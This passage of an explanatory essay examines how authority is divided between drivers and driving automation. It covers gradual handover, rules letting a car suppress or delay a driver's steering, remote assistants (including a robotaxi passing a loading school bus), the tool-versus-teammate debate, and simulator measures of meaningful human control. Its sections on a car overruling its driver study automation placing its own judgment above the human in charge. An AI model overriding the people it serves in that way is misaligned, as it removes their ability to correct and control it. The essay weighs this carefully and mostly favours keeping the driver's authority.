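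*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared continuous steering support with support that acted only when the car had drifted half a metre. Both kinds prevented large errors among the 32 participants. Continuous support kept the car nearer the centre of the lane, but drivers' steering forces varied more, which suggests that they were sometimes working against the automation. When the researchers switched the support off unexpectedly, the continuous kind left short-lived after-effects in drivers' steering.

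Those after-effects are a reason to fade support out gradually. But the participants already had their hands on the wheel and were steering along an ordinary road, so the experiments provide little evidence about drivers who have just put down a tablet. They also don't show what happens when the automation is wrong. If the car has missed a pedestrian, the driver has to overcome a motor that is holding the wheel straight, although that resistance may reveal the car's mistake sooner.

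The regulation allows a limited form of gradual handover. When the automation switches off, the car must not automatically start another system that continuously steers or controls speed, but it may provide steering support that fades as the driver gets used to the task. At 130 km/h, the car travels 144 metres during a 4-second fade, so the support should end early if an attentive driver steers firmly.

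### Protections that stay on whoever is driving

When a driver takes over, the regulation requires that switching off the automation not switch off automatic emergency braking, stability control or other systems that act only when a collision is imminent. A driver who has just looked up from a film is more likely than most to need them.

Speed limits can work in the same way. Braking hard, the Ford in Philadelphia would have needed 65 metres to stop from its actual speed but only 25 metres from the legal limit. A cap on the speed at which the automation will operate takes no authority away from the driver, who can still drive faster by hand. Limiting the car's speed during manual driving is harder to justify, because a system using an out-of-date map could hold the car to 50 km/h on a motorway while a lorry approaches from behind. The driver should be able to override such a limit by pressing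 the accelerator firmly.

### When the car should resist the driver

A driver startled by a takeover request may turn the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. The regulation requires the car to ignore steering inputs too weak or too short to be deliberate, and the threshold must account for whether the driver is attentive. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may also reduce or suppress any input that would create an imminent risk of collision.

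Even an accurate system will sometimes block a driver who is right. Suppose that 2% of sudden steering inputs would cause a crash, and that the car correctly blocks 95% of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 inputs, it blocks 190 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so about a third of its interventions are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but dangerous inputs are probably rare in real driving too, which makes false interventions hard to avoid.

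Some of those mistakes would occur in silent failures. Suppose a driver swerves toward a car in the next lane to avoid a pedestrian the automation has not detected. The automation detects only that the driver is about to cause a collision. Suppressing the driver's steering input would meet the regulation's condition, but the car would then hit the pedestrian, which might be far more harmful than a minor collision with the other car.

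This is the strongest reason to give the driver final authority. Another is that it would be unfair to hold drivers responsible for a crash that the car prevented them from avoiding. Drivers also need to be able to predict what the controls will do, especially in an emergency.

The case against giving the driver final authority is that the driver may be drunk, half asleep or badly confused, and people outside the car have not agreed to bear that risk. The simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues supports taking control back from distracted drivers, but the simulated car always detected nearby obstacles. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but its detailed provisions allow the delays and suppression described above.

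A reasonable compromise is to treat the brake differently from the steering and accelerator. The brake pedal should nearly always work, because slowing down is usually safe even if the driver has misjudged the situation. The car can briefly resist steering or acceleration if there is clear evidence that the input would cause a serious collision, but it should yield if the driver persists and appears alert. It should also record each intervention so that engineers can find out how often intervening was a mistake.

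### What remote assistants do

A robotaxi has no driver to override it or take over if it fails. If it cannot find a way to continue, it can send a request for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or makes decisions but does not steer the vehicle continuously.

Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes six jobs that people do for automated vehicles, on site or remotely. Operators control the steering or speed continuously, and supervisors watch and step in without being asked. Deciders answer specific questions from the automation, while responders deal with open-ended problems such as a crash. Some people stand by to take on any of these jobs, and others maintain the vehicles. By these definitions, a Level 2 driver is a supervisor. A remote assistant is mostly a decider but may become a responder when a car is stuck.

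In a 2024 description of its service, Waymo wrote that its assistants can view live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. Koopman lists decisions that remote assistants may make, depending on the company:

- what a traffic signal or a person directing traffic means
- whether a shape is a person or an optical effect
- whether a car may enter the opposing lane to get round an obstruction
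- whether it is safe to move after a crash

A remote assistant who answers the car's questions cannot catch a sudden error, because the car must first detect that it needs help, send a question and wait while the assistant works out what is happening. Video may also fail to show something important, such as a person under the car.

An assistant's answer can be out of date by the time it arrives. If the assistant takes 10 seconds to confirm that a crossing is clear, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s can cover 14 metres in that time. Designers should therefore make each answer expire after a few seconds and have the car check the road again before it moves.

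The number of assistants matters too. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough if most cars need no help, but if 300 cars needed help at once and each request took 2 minutes, the last cars would wait about 8 minutes. Such surges are plausible because one event can stop many cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

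Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, says that safety must not depend on the connection to a remote assistant. He says the car must first detect the problem and reduce the risk by itself, then call for help over a reliable link. A skilled assistant must be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act. Remote assistance therefore cannot replace a minimal risk manoeuvre and comes after it, or at least after the car has slowed down.

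### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi encountered a school bus loading students in Austin, Texas, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus was on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic to stop.

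The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, which had its stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant replied. The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped, detected its uncertainty and contacted a human assistant, so the first steps on Koopman's list had worked. The failure occurred when the assistant answered. The NTSB has not yet determined why, but the assistant may have been careless or the video may have been unclear.

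The question also needed a safer design, because a wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "yes" would only have delayed it briefly. The car could require stronger evidence for a "no", such as agreement from a second assistant. As with separately trained perception models, a second opinion helps much less if both assistants misread the same poor image.

### Whether remote assistants have a safety role

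Companies that run driverless vehicles generally describe remote assistants as advisers. Motional says in *Smart Choices* that its agents work with its software to "review and verify" the best way to proceed, but do not drive or control the car. Edward Markey, an American senator, began investigating seven companies in February 2026, according to *the Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report* from his office. In a reply his office published, the truck developer Aurora wrote that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions and that the driving system is responsible for the vehicle's behaviour.

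Koopman rejects the companies' distinction: "If RA [the remote assistant] affects behavior, they are involved." He argues that there is no point in asking the assistant a question unless the answer can change what the car does. If it can, a bad answer can contribute to a crash, so the assistant has a safety role. Koopman adds that identifying an object or the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, though not all of it.

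The companies have a point about control, because an assistant who says "go" does not press the accelerator, and the car can still brake if someone steps in front of it. This limits the harm from a wrong answer only if the car can detect the error, and in Austin the car did not reject the answer. Koopman also describes a Waymo robotaxi that ran a red light in January 2024 after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

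Koopman's argument about the assistant's role is convincing, but he treats who should pay or take the blame as a separate question. He would hold assistants and their employers accountable only to the extent that they could have avoided contributing to the harm, and he thinks it unjust to blame people for mistakes that a badly designed job makes inevitable. In his earlier essay, he preferred to hold the manufacturer responsible for accepting bad advice. A company can therefore accept that its assistants affect safety without making them take the blame for its software.

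Accepting that role requires training, licences, limits on working hours and records of each decision. Waymo says that all its assistants hold driving licences and undergo background checks and drug tests. Senator Markey's office objects that a substantial share of them have no American licence, which matters if they have to interpret American road rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces new standards for remote staff. Someone who has a licence and knows the rules of the road may still be unable to understand an unfamiliar junction from a video feed in a few seconds. Companies should test that ability separately, using recorded incidents with known correct answers.

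## Choosing between a teammate and a tool

Whether a car should ever overrule its driver is part of a wider disagreement about whether to think of automation as a tool or a teammate. Some researchers regard it as a tool, however much it does by itself, and want designers to give people as much understanding and control of it as possible. Others regard it as a teammate that shares the person's goal, keeps track of what they are doing and compensates for some of their mistakes. Most of this debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in general, but the two views can lead to different car designs.

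Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the disagreement to two publications from the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities supplement their own. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart treated the computer as part of a system, along with language, working methods and training, that makes a person better at solving hard problems. A car designer who follows Licklider will ask how driver and car should reach decisions together, while one who follows Engelbart will ask what the driver needs to stay in charge.

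### The case for a tool

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known advocate of tools. In a 2021 essay, he recalls public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on knowledge of the user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and control. He still does, and he expects future technologies to be "supertools and active appliances" more often than teammates, partners or collaborators.

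Shneiderman's central claim in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is that automation need not reduce human control. On the usual single scale, a person loses control as the machine gains it. Shneiderman replaces this with two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control, and says a design can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, is highly automated, but the photographer still decides what picture to take.

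Shneiderman also thinks the word "teammate" misleads designers. Computers have no emotions, and he argues that machine learning still fails in unfamiliar situations because it lacks common sense. Designers who try to imitate people may build something that seems friendly, when Shneiderman's "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable designs" would serve users better. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects to "partner" for a similar reason. He says calling AI a partner treats it as human, when only its answers matter.

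For cars, the most important part of Shneiderman's argument is about responsibility. He writes that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do "because they, not the machines, are responsible". He wants every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder so that investigators can review failures and near misses. He proposes "safety-first cars" instead of self-driving cars, with better driver interfaces and improved versions of proven features such as collision avoidance.

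The camera comparison also shows a weakness in this argument. A photographer handles the camera the whole time and can usually retake a bad picture. A Level 2 driver has a great deal of control in principle, because they can override the car at any moment, but they may not do so in time after an hour of watching an empty motorway. Bainbridge's argument about standby duty applies whether the designer calls the car a supertool or a teammate. To place a car on Shneiderman's second scale, a designer would have to measure what drivers manage to do, as well as check that the pedals and steering wheel respond.

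### The case for a teammate

McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, asked fellow human-factors researchers in an online discussion whether a machine is a tool or a teammate. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University answered that teammates depend on one another, have different roles and work towards a common goal, a definition that doesn't require a human mind. McCarthy had mentioned search-and-rescue teams that pair people with dogs, and Cooke quoted one of her own articles: "we may do better to consider machine teammates as members of another species." In her view, calling a machine a teammate lets designers use what researchers already know about how teams form, train and perform, without putting the machine in control or making it human-like.

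The comparison with a working dog suits a car quite well. A handler learns what the dog can do better than a person and what it can't do at all. A driver has to learn similar things about a car, which may hold its lane tirelessly but fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. However, a handler and a dog train together, while someone who rents a car may drive away after a minute's introduction. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University pointed out in the discussion that people must also revise their idea of what an agent can do each time its software changes. He thought that giving them an accurate idea mattered more than choosing whether to call the agent a teammate or a tool.

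The most useful guidance from this side is a set of conditions that Klein and colleagues (2004) proposed for automation that is to be a "team player". Michael Rayo of Ohio State University listed them in McCarthy's discussion. They translate into requirements for a car as follows:

- **Basic Compact.** Each party agrees, usually without saying so, to keep the joint work going and to tell the other when it can't. A car that stops steering after an accidental nudge, without making this obvious to the driver, breaks the compact. So does a Level 3 driver who goes to sleep.
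- **Common ground.** Driver and car have compatible information about the things that matter, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead.
- **Observable.** The driver can tell what the car is doing and what it is about to do.
- **Predictable.** The car behaves as the driver expects. Ford's cruise control failed this condition for any owner who didn't know that it ignored some stationary vehicles above 105 km/h.
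- **Directable.** The driver can change what the car does, for instance by telling it to stay out of the fast lane.

Shneiderman would presumably accept most of this list, because he also wants designs that people can understand, predict and control. Only the Basic Compact clearly goes further. It places duties on both the driver and the car, which is a reason to design the car to check on the driver.

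Rayo also argues that "tool" is a dangerous word, because it hides how such machines affect people's thinking. Unlike a hammer, which has little effect on what a carpenter notices, a display that draws boxes around vehicles changes where a driver looks. Christopher Miller, another participant, said he blames himself if he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame a computer or robot that does something harmful. Since people already treat complex machines rather like teammates, he thinks researchers should at least allow the idea.

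McCarthy calls automation a tool if it needs human supervision. He would begin to call a system a teammate if it makes decisions within a set domain and can coordinate with people. A Level 2 car is a tool by that test, because the driver must supervise it throughout. A Level 3 car might qualify as a teammate, depending on how well it manages the handover.

According to *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, O'Neill and colleagues hold that a human-autonomy team exists only if the people recognise the machine as a team member. This definition is harder to use in design because the same car could be a teammate for one driver and a tool for another. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* avoids this difficulty by using "teaming" for the process of working together. It says the term does not imply human-like agency, and it calls for clear lines of authority and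 responsibility, a position close to Shneiderman's.

### How driver and car could decide together

Two frameworks apply the teammate view to driving. In *A Supportive Situation Awareness Model for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Collaborative Driving*, Kridalukmana, Lu and Naderpour (2020) treat the driver as the superior and the automation as a subordinate. They explain that existing models of team awareness assume each member also has their own goals, as soldiers do when an army sends them to scout different parts of a district. A car has no goals of its own but pursues some of the driver's, such as keeping a safe distance. In their account, it changes lanes only with the driver's permission.

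The driver and the car also monitor each other's driving, and each can take over as a backup. In this model, the car may brake for an inattentive driver because the driver also wants to avoid a crash. Kridalukmana and colleagues see overreliance as a coordination failure in which drivers do not understand what their non-human teammate is doing, and they recommend making the car's decisions more transparent.

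*Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, 2016) gives driver and car more equal roles. Each assesses the situation and chooses an action in parallel. They can reach a joint decision if they have common goals (arriving safely), common norms (obeying traffic rules) and enough experience of each other's limits. If they disagree, software in the car arbitrates, which the paper describes as a fast negotiation rather than a switch that hands the decision to one side. If the driver wants to turn left at a junction and the car plans to turn right, the result must be a left or right turn, not driving straight ahead.

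In the version they built for a driving simulator, the software selects the manoeuvre with the most total support from driver and car. In symbols, it chooses the manoeuvre m that maximises

s_d(m) + s_c(m),

where s_d is the driver's support and s_c the car's. Adding support in this way can go wrong when only one of them has the crucial information. Let each divide one unit of support between braking and changing lane. A driver who sees a motorcycle alongside gives 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to changing lane. The car has missed the motorcycle and gives 0.05 to braking and 0.95 to changing lane. Braking gets 0.95 in total and changing lane gets 1.05, so the car moves into the motorcycle's path. A designer could prevent this by ruling out any manoeuvre that either side strongly rejects, but would then need a default, such as braking in lane, for cases where each rejects the other's plan.

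Altendorf and colleagues want the driver to be able to intervene quickly if the car fails to react to a stopping vehicle, but they also say the arbitration software needs the authority to make the final decision. This is reasonable only if, as they require, the driver and the car can each do all of the driving alone. Ford's BlueCruise cars could not, since at motorway speed they might not respond to a stopped vehicle. Negotiating with a car that has not detected the hazard could delay the driver's response.

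The same paper cites anti-lock brakes as a success for cooperation between driver and car. Drivers once had to pump the pedal in an emergency to keep control, but now they press it fully and the car regulates the braking. Shneiderman could also claim this example, because the driver decides to brake and the automation makes that decision work better. The two views are easy to reconcile when the car only carries out the driver's choice, but they conflict when driver and car choose different things.

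### How little of the evidence comes from driving

The wider debate continues with little reference to cars. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, covers AI in human-machine systems in general. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a third metaphor, the "sidekick", for a machine that does some of the work and helps the person do the rest. A car that brakes for a hazard and marks it on the windscreen fits this description, but the paper's cases come from intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. The metaphor also doesn't show what the sidekick should do when the person is about to make a mistake.

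Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed research on AI in decision support under four headings: interaction design, trust, frameworks for collaboration, and healthcare. Driving is not among them. They conclude that most current systems are passive because designers have concentrated on explanations, and that a real teammate would adapt to the situation and negotiate authority with the person. They also describe a "fluency trap", in which people trust a system more because it communicates smoothly, but don't make better decisions. In the windscreen experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing the car's planned path raised trust without clearly improving takeovers, which is consistent with this trap.

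The call to negotiate authority transfers less well to driving. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic aid can often order another test. A car at 120 km/h covers 200 metres in 6 seconds, which hardly gives the driver time to understand one suggestion, let alone answer it. Any negotiation in an emergency has to happen through the wheel and pedals, as in shared control, or follow rules that the designer fixed in advance.

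Studies that use the word "team" often study different things. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) screened 252 papers and removed 111 that used "human-AI teaming" only to mean the performance of a system that includes people and AI. They eventually analysed 53 experimental papers, sorted the teams into five types and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. Their scheme helps show how much driving differs from many of these experiments. A Level 3 handover is sequential, because one party acts and then the other does. Steering shared between driver and automation is closer to reciprocal, because the two interact continuously. Results from a team that plans a rescue by discussion may not apply to either the handover or shared steering.

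More worryingly, Tong reports from a meta-analysis that people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on judgements and decisions, though they did better together at creating content. A takeover is a decision, but this finding does not necessarily favour leaving the car in charge. The comparison requires an AI that can do the task alone, and a car issues a takeover request because it may not be able to.

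### The effect of a label or a voice

Some experiments have tested the word "teammate" directly. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports a survey and two experiments on how AI's role affects people's acceptance of it. In the survey of 751 employees who used AI at work, those who regarded it as a teammate credited it with more agency (the ability to plan and pursue goals) and more capacity to feel. The survey doesn't show which belief came first, so in the two experiments students imagined a newcomer joining their team, and the word used to describe the newcomer varied.

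The first experiment, with 485 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "support". It also varied the kind of work and whether the newcomer was an AI or a person. Students rated the AI teammate's agency at 4.68 on a seven-point scale and the AI support's at 4.35, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The second experiment, with 505 students, described only an AI and varied only the label, "teammate" or "tool". The effects were clearer, with "teammate" making the AI seem to have more agency and more feeling.

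The label's effect on acceptance was mixed. Through its effect on perceived agency, the label raised ratings of usefulness by 0.10 points, ease of interaction by 0.09 and willingness to interact by 0.13. But with perceived agency and feeling held constant, it lowered these ratings by larger amounts (0.27, 0.42 and 0.35, respectively). *What's in a Name?* warns that forcing the label on people may have hidden drawbacks.

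The participants were students imagining an office task, and none of them had to take over anything. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues similarly asked 217 people to evaluate an imagined work team in which AI was either a teammate or a tool. Neither experiment shows how a label would affect a driver. The result on agency is still a reason for caution with a Level 2 car, because a driver who believes the car can plan and pursue goals may watch the road less closely.

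A human-like voice raises the same concern more directly. In McCarthy's discussion, Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University cited a 2014 study by Waytz and colleagues as evidence that giving a self-driving car a human name and voice can increase people's trust and make it seem more competent. Because a name and voice don't improve the car's ability to detect a stopped lorry, any trust they add makes overreliance more likely. Tulk Jesso added that the impression of a mind collapses as soon as the machine does something "mindless", so an owner might trust the car too much before its first obvious mistake and too little afterwards.

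In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson says that people value competence in AI much more than likability, though likability still matters. This suggests that carmakers have less to gain from a charming voice than they may think. Designers can still use a plain voice that states the hazard and what the driver should do, without a name, small talk or "I".

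### Where the two views lead to different designs

| Decision | Tool | Teammate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has final authority? | The driver, apart from fixed protections such as emergency braking | It depends on the situation, and arbitration may favour the car | In a simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues, taking control back from distracted drivers reduced crashes, but the car detected nearby obstacles perfectly |
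| May the car assess the driver? | Yes, in order to warn | Yes, and it may use the result to change its timing, its help and who has control | Ford's system classified the driver in San Antonio as attentive although he looked at the road for only 1 of the last 5 seconds |
| Does it start conversations? | Only to warn; other information is on a display | Yes, it offers information and suggestions unasked | Kridalukmana and colleagues cite research in which offering information unasked worked better, in teams whose members had separate goals |
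| Does it have a human-like voice? | No | Optional | A human name and voice can raise trust and apparent competence, according to research cited in McCarthy's discussion; the "teammate" label had mixed effects in *What's in a Name?* |
| Who answers for a crash? | People and companies | People and companies, but joint decisions make their shares harder to establish | Mostly argument; records of each input would help |

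In the rows on voice and responsibility, the two sides differ less than the language of the debate suggests. Cooke says a machine teammate need not be human-like, so a designer can accept her whole argument and still give the car a plain voice. Neither side gives a practical way to hold the car itself responsible. Altendorf and colleagues note that whoever controls the car at a given moment may not be the one with authority or responsibility. If arbitration software overrules a driver, investigators need a record of the driver's and the software's intended actions. Meaningful human control also includes being able to trace the outcome to a person who can answer for it.

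Both sides also have good reasons to want driver monitoring, but they differ over how far the car should act on it. A false warning annoys an attentive driver, but a car that wrongly classifies the driver as unfit may block a steering input the driver needs to make. The more control the car can take based on its assessment, the more accurate that assessment has to be. The evidence from Ford's cars is much stronger for using monitoring to warn the driver or slow the car than for using it to lock the driver out of the controls.

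The evidence on starting conversations is weaker than it looks in the table. Kridalukmana and colleagues say that a car has no goals separate from the driver's, so the research they cite describes a different sort of team. A remark at the right moment could help a Level 3 driver put down a tablet before a junction. At Level 2, however, frequent remarks could lead the driver to expect the car to always speak up, and that expectation makes silent failures dangerous.

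### One motorway takeover under both designs

The designs in use can be compared using the example of a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h in the slow lane of a motorway while its driver reads. A lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, and a motorcycle is coming up from behind in the fast lane, where the driver can't easily see it. The car detects the lorry when it is 200 metres, or 6 seconds, away, and has also detected the motorcycle.

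1. **A few minutes before.** Both designs show clearly that the automation is on and check that the driver is awake. The tool design displays the traffic ahead for the driver to consult. The teammate design estimates how long this driver will need to respond and may say that traffic is getting heavier.
2. **The car detects the lorry.** Both designs do the same thing. The car sounds a tone, vibrates the seat, says "Stopped lorry" and starts braking at 3 m/s². At that rate it would stop after 185 metres, 15 metres short of the lorry.
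3. **Two seconds later, the driver looks up.** The tool design marks the lorry and the motorcycle and leaves the choice to the driver. The teammate design also recommends braking and marks the fast lane as unavailable. Altendorf and colleagues point out that a driver who sees that the car isn't offering a manoeuvre may start to wonder why, and so find the vehicle in the blind spot.
4. **After 3 seconds, the driver steers left.** The car has slowed to 88 km/h and is 114 metres from the lorry. The tool design vibrates the wheel as a warning but follows the driver if they keep turning. The teammate design arbitrates, and since changing lane would hit the motorcycle, it holds the lane and keeps braking.
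5. **The driver takes over fully.** In both designs emergency braking stays on, and the car shows that it has stopped steering.
6. **Afterwards.** Both designs keep a record. The tool design makes it available to engineers and investigators. The teammate design may also use it to adjust to this driver, for instance by warning them earlier next time.

Detection, the first warning, braking and the record are therefore much the same in both designs. The designs differ most at the fourth step, where the teammate design does better. A hard stop from 88 km/h takes only about 37 metres, so the driver does not need to change lane, and the car's refusal protects the motorcyclist.

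The result reverses if the motorcycle is a false detection and the driver is swerving to avoid a pedestrian the car has missed, as in the earlier example of a suppressed steering input. The better design depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs and how much harm it does. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the driver is right, L_c the harm when the car blocks a driver who is right, and L_d the harm when it follows a driver who is wrong. Giving the driver the final say does less harm on average when

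qL_c > (1 − q)L_d, which means q > L_d/(L_c + L_d).

If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the driver should have the final say if drivers are right in more than half of conflicts. In the earlier invented example of a car that blocks dangerous steering, 98 of the 288 blocked inputs were harmless, so q was about 34%. Letting the driver decide would be better only if blocking a correct driver did at least about twice as much harm as following a mistaken one.

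A designer cannot determine q from either metaphor. It will differ between cars and drivers, and it should fall as the automation gets better at detecting hazards. This is a reason to leave the driver's authority nearly intact at first and let the car resist more only after records from real driving show that it is usually right. For a Level 2 car that still misses stopped vehicles, the tool view is the safer starting point for dividing authority. Klein and colleagues' conditions remain a good checklist for the car's displays and warnings.

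### An experiment that would separate the views

An experiment comparing a teammate with a tool would work better if it varied the car's authority over steering separately from how the car communicates. Half of the drivers would have the final say over steering, and half would have a car that arbitrates. Within each half, some would have a car with a name and a human-like voice that starts conversations, and the others a car with tones and plain phrases. Sensors, warnings and braking would be identical. Experiments that change only the label can't settle the question, because the machine does the same thing under either name. Comparing a conversational car that arbitrates with a less talkative one that leaves the final say to the driver would help little, because nobody could tell which difference mattered.

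Each driver would face one of three events: the driver is likely to make a mistake that the car can detect, the car misses something that the driver can see, or the driver and car have different plans that would both work. The tool view predicts that drivers will crash less often in the second event when they have the final say, and will watch the road more closely in the plain car. The teammate view predicts that arbitration will prevent crashes in the first event, do little harm in the second because it takes account of the driver's input, and resolve the third without a dangerous compromise. Supporters of a more active car would also expect its remarks to leave drivers better prepared.

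The experiment would have to be large. If one design led to a crash in 20% of events and the other in 10%, researchers would need about 200 drivers with each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By including every combination of authority and presentation, they could test both factors with the same 400 drivers, but only for one event. Drivers who have met one failure will expect another, so each should meet only one, and testing three events would take about 1,200 drivers. Testing whether a human-like voice changes the effect of arbitration by the same ten percentage points would take about four times as many.

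A smaller study could start with the event in which the car misses something, because a wrong choice about authority in that event could turn the driver's correct response into a crash. The study might also show that the best design combines features of a teammate and a tool, such as a car that arbitrates like a teammate in a few well-tested situations but looks and sounds like a machine.

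## Testing whether the driver is in control

Any trial of these designs needs a way to tell whether the driver is in control. Trials usually measure takeover time, but a driver can respond quickly but badly. The other common measures are also useful but incomplete.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | How soon the driver acted | Whether the action was right. In a silent failure, there is also no request to start the clock |
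| Smallest time to collision | How close the car came to a crash, given the speeds at that moment | A car 10 metres behind another at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so it has no time to collision at all |
| Lane position | How steadily the car kept its lane | A driver who should have swerved round a pedestrian and didn't gets a perfect score |
| Missed hazards | Whether the driver responded at all | Needless responses. A driver who brakes at every junction misses nothing |
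| Situation awareness | What the driver noticed and understood | Whether the driver had the time and skill to act on it |
| Trust | How willing the driver is to rely on the car | Whether the car deserves it |

Time to collision can also make an adequate response look like a bad one. Suppose a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If the gap is s, the closing speed c and the relative deceleration b, then, as Wang and Zhou show, the time to collision changes at a rate of

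−1 + sb/c².

Time to collision rises only when the driver's braking, b, exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Here that threshold is 2 m/s². A driver who brakes at 1.5 m/s² will stop closing with about 17 metres to spare, even though the time to collision falls at first. Testers should therefore also compare the driver's braking with the minimum needed to avoid a crash, c²/(2s), which here is 1 m/s².

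Improving one measure can worsen another. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures for takeovers with and without time pressure, cutting the time budget from 10 seconds to 5 would make takeovers more than a second faster but reduce the time left afterwards from about 6.6 seconds to 2.9. Stiffer steering support keeps the car nearer the centre of its lane but makes it harder to steer round an obstacle the car hasn't detected. A display can also raise trust more than it improves takeovers, as showing the planned path did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

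Testers should choose the main measure before the trial, because it is easy to find some measure on which a design looks good. For silent failures, the best main measure is usually whether the driver prevented the crash, together with the number of needless takeovers. The other measures help explain the result.

### Meaningful human control

Performance measures don't assess whether it is fair to give the driver the job, but the standard of meaningful human control covers this too. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explain its two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

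Tracking means that the car's behaviour responds to the reasons of all the relevant people, not only the driver. A driver may want to give a cyclist plenty of room, while lawmakers express their reasons through speed limits. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise drove through a work zone far above the speed limit. It responded to the speed the driver wanted but not to the reasons for the limit.

Tracing means that at least one person, not necessarily the driver, understands the system and can answer for what it does. For example, an investigator can trace the 105 km/h cut-off in Ford's cruise control to Ford. A driver who had never heard of the cut-off could hardly answer for it, even though drivers are responsible for watching the road.

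Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned these conditions into four properties that a designer can work with:

1. The designers define where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and keep it there.
2. The driver and the car have compatible pictures of each other and of the road.
3. The driver has the ability and the authority to control the outcome.
4. Each of the car's actions has a link to a person who knows that they are responsible.

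### The Delft experiment

George and colleagues tried to measure the last three properties in a driving simulator at TU Delft. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and steered along a two-way rural road. The car held a steady 50 km/h and the pedals did nothing. Participants had to overtake nine slower vehicles, some of them motorcycles, while five other vehicles came towards them.

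After practising, each participant drove the route once by hand and eight times with automation, at about 103 seconds a trip. On every automated trip, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected it. Four of these trips used shared control, and the other four used traded control, in which the steering motor disengaged when the driver applied a small force, then gradually re-engaged once the driver had eased off for a second.

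After each trip, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they had felt in control and responsible, and how far they and the car had understood each other and worked together. They also rated safety and trust. The researchers compared these ratings with the recordings of the participants' driving.

With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often, needed less force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcycle than with traded control. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but part of it may come from how the researchers detected a reaction. In shared control, they recorded when driver and motor began to push against each other, which might happen even if the driver only held the wheel still. In traded control, they recorded when the motor gave way. They also counted interventions differently. The longer time to collision is better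 evidence for shared control, though that difference was only 0.35 standard deviations.

### The gap between feeling in control and being in control

The researchers predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. If no links existed and the tests were independent, 15 tests would still produce at least one false positive at the usual 5% level about half the time. This result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

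Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control. This result is weaker (p = 0.014) and would not be significant after the statistical correction. Drivers reacted faster and felt more in control under shared control than under traded control, which doesn't fit the explanation that feeling in control makes drivers complacent and less watchful. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which makes drivers more aware of their own influence. If that is right, a designer who relied on ratings of control could prefer the system that leaves drivers less time.

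Drivers' feeling of being understood is also a poor measure of whether they are in control. The automation followed a recorded path and could not respond to their intentions, yet they felt more understood when it resisted them less. A manufacturer could probably raise this score by weakening the motor, without making the car any better at adapting its plans to the driver.

Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, probably in part because the researchers had told them they were responsible. Feeling responsible satisfies only part of the tracing condition. A driver can accept responsibility for a failure they had no real chance of preventing, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could trace a crash to the right person.

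George and colleagues present their results as a trial of the method, not as general findings about drivers. The method is worth keeping because a tester who collected only ratings or only driving data would have missed the disagreement between the two.

### Simulators, test tracks and ordinary roads

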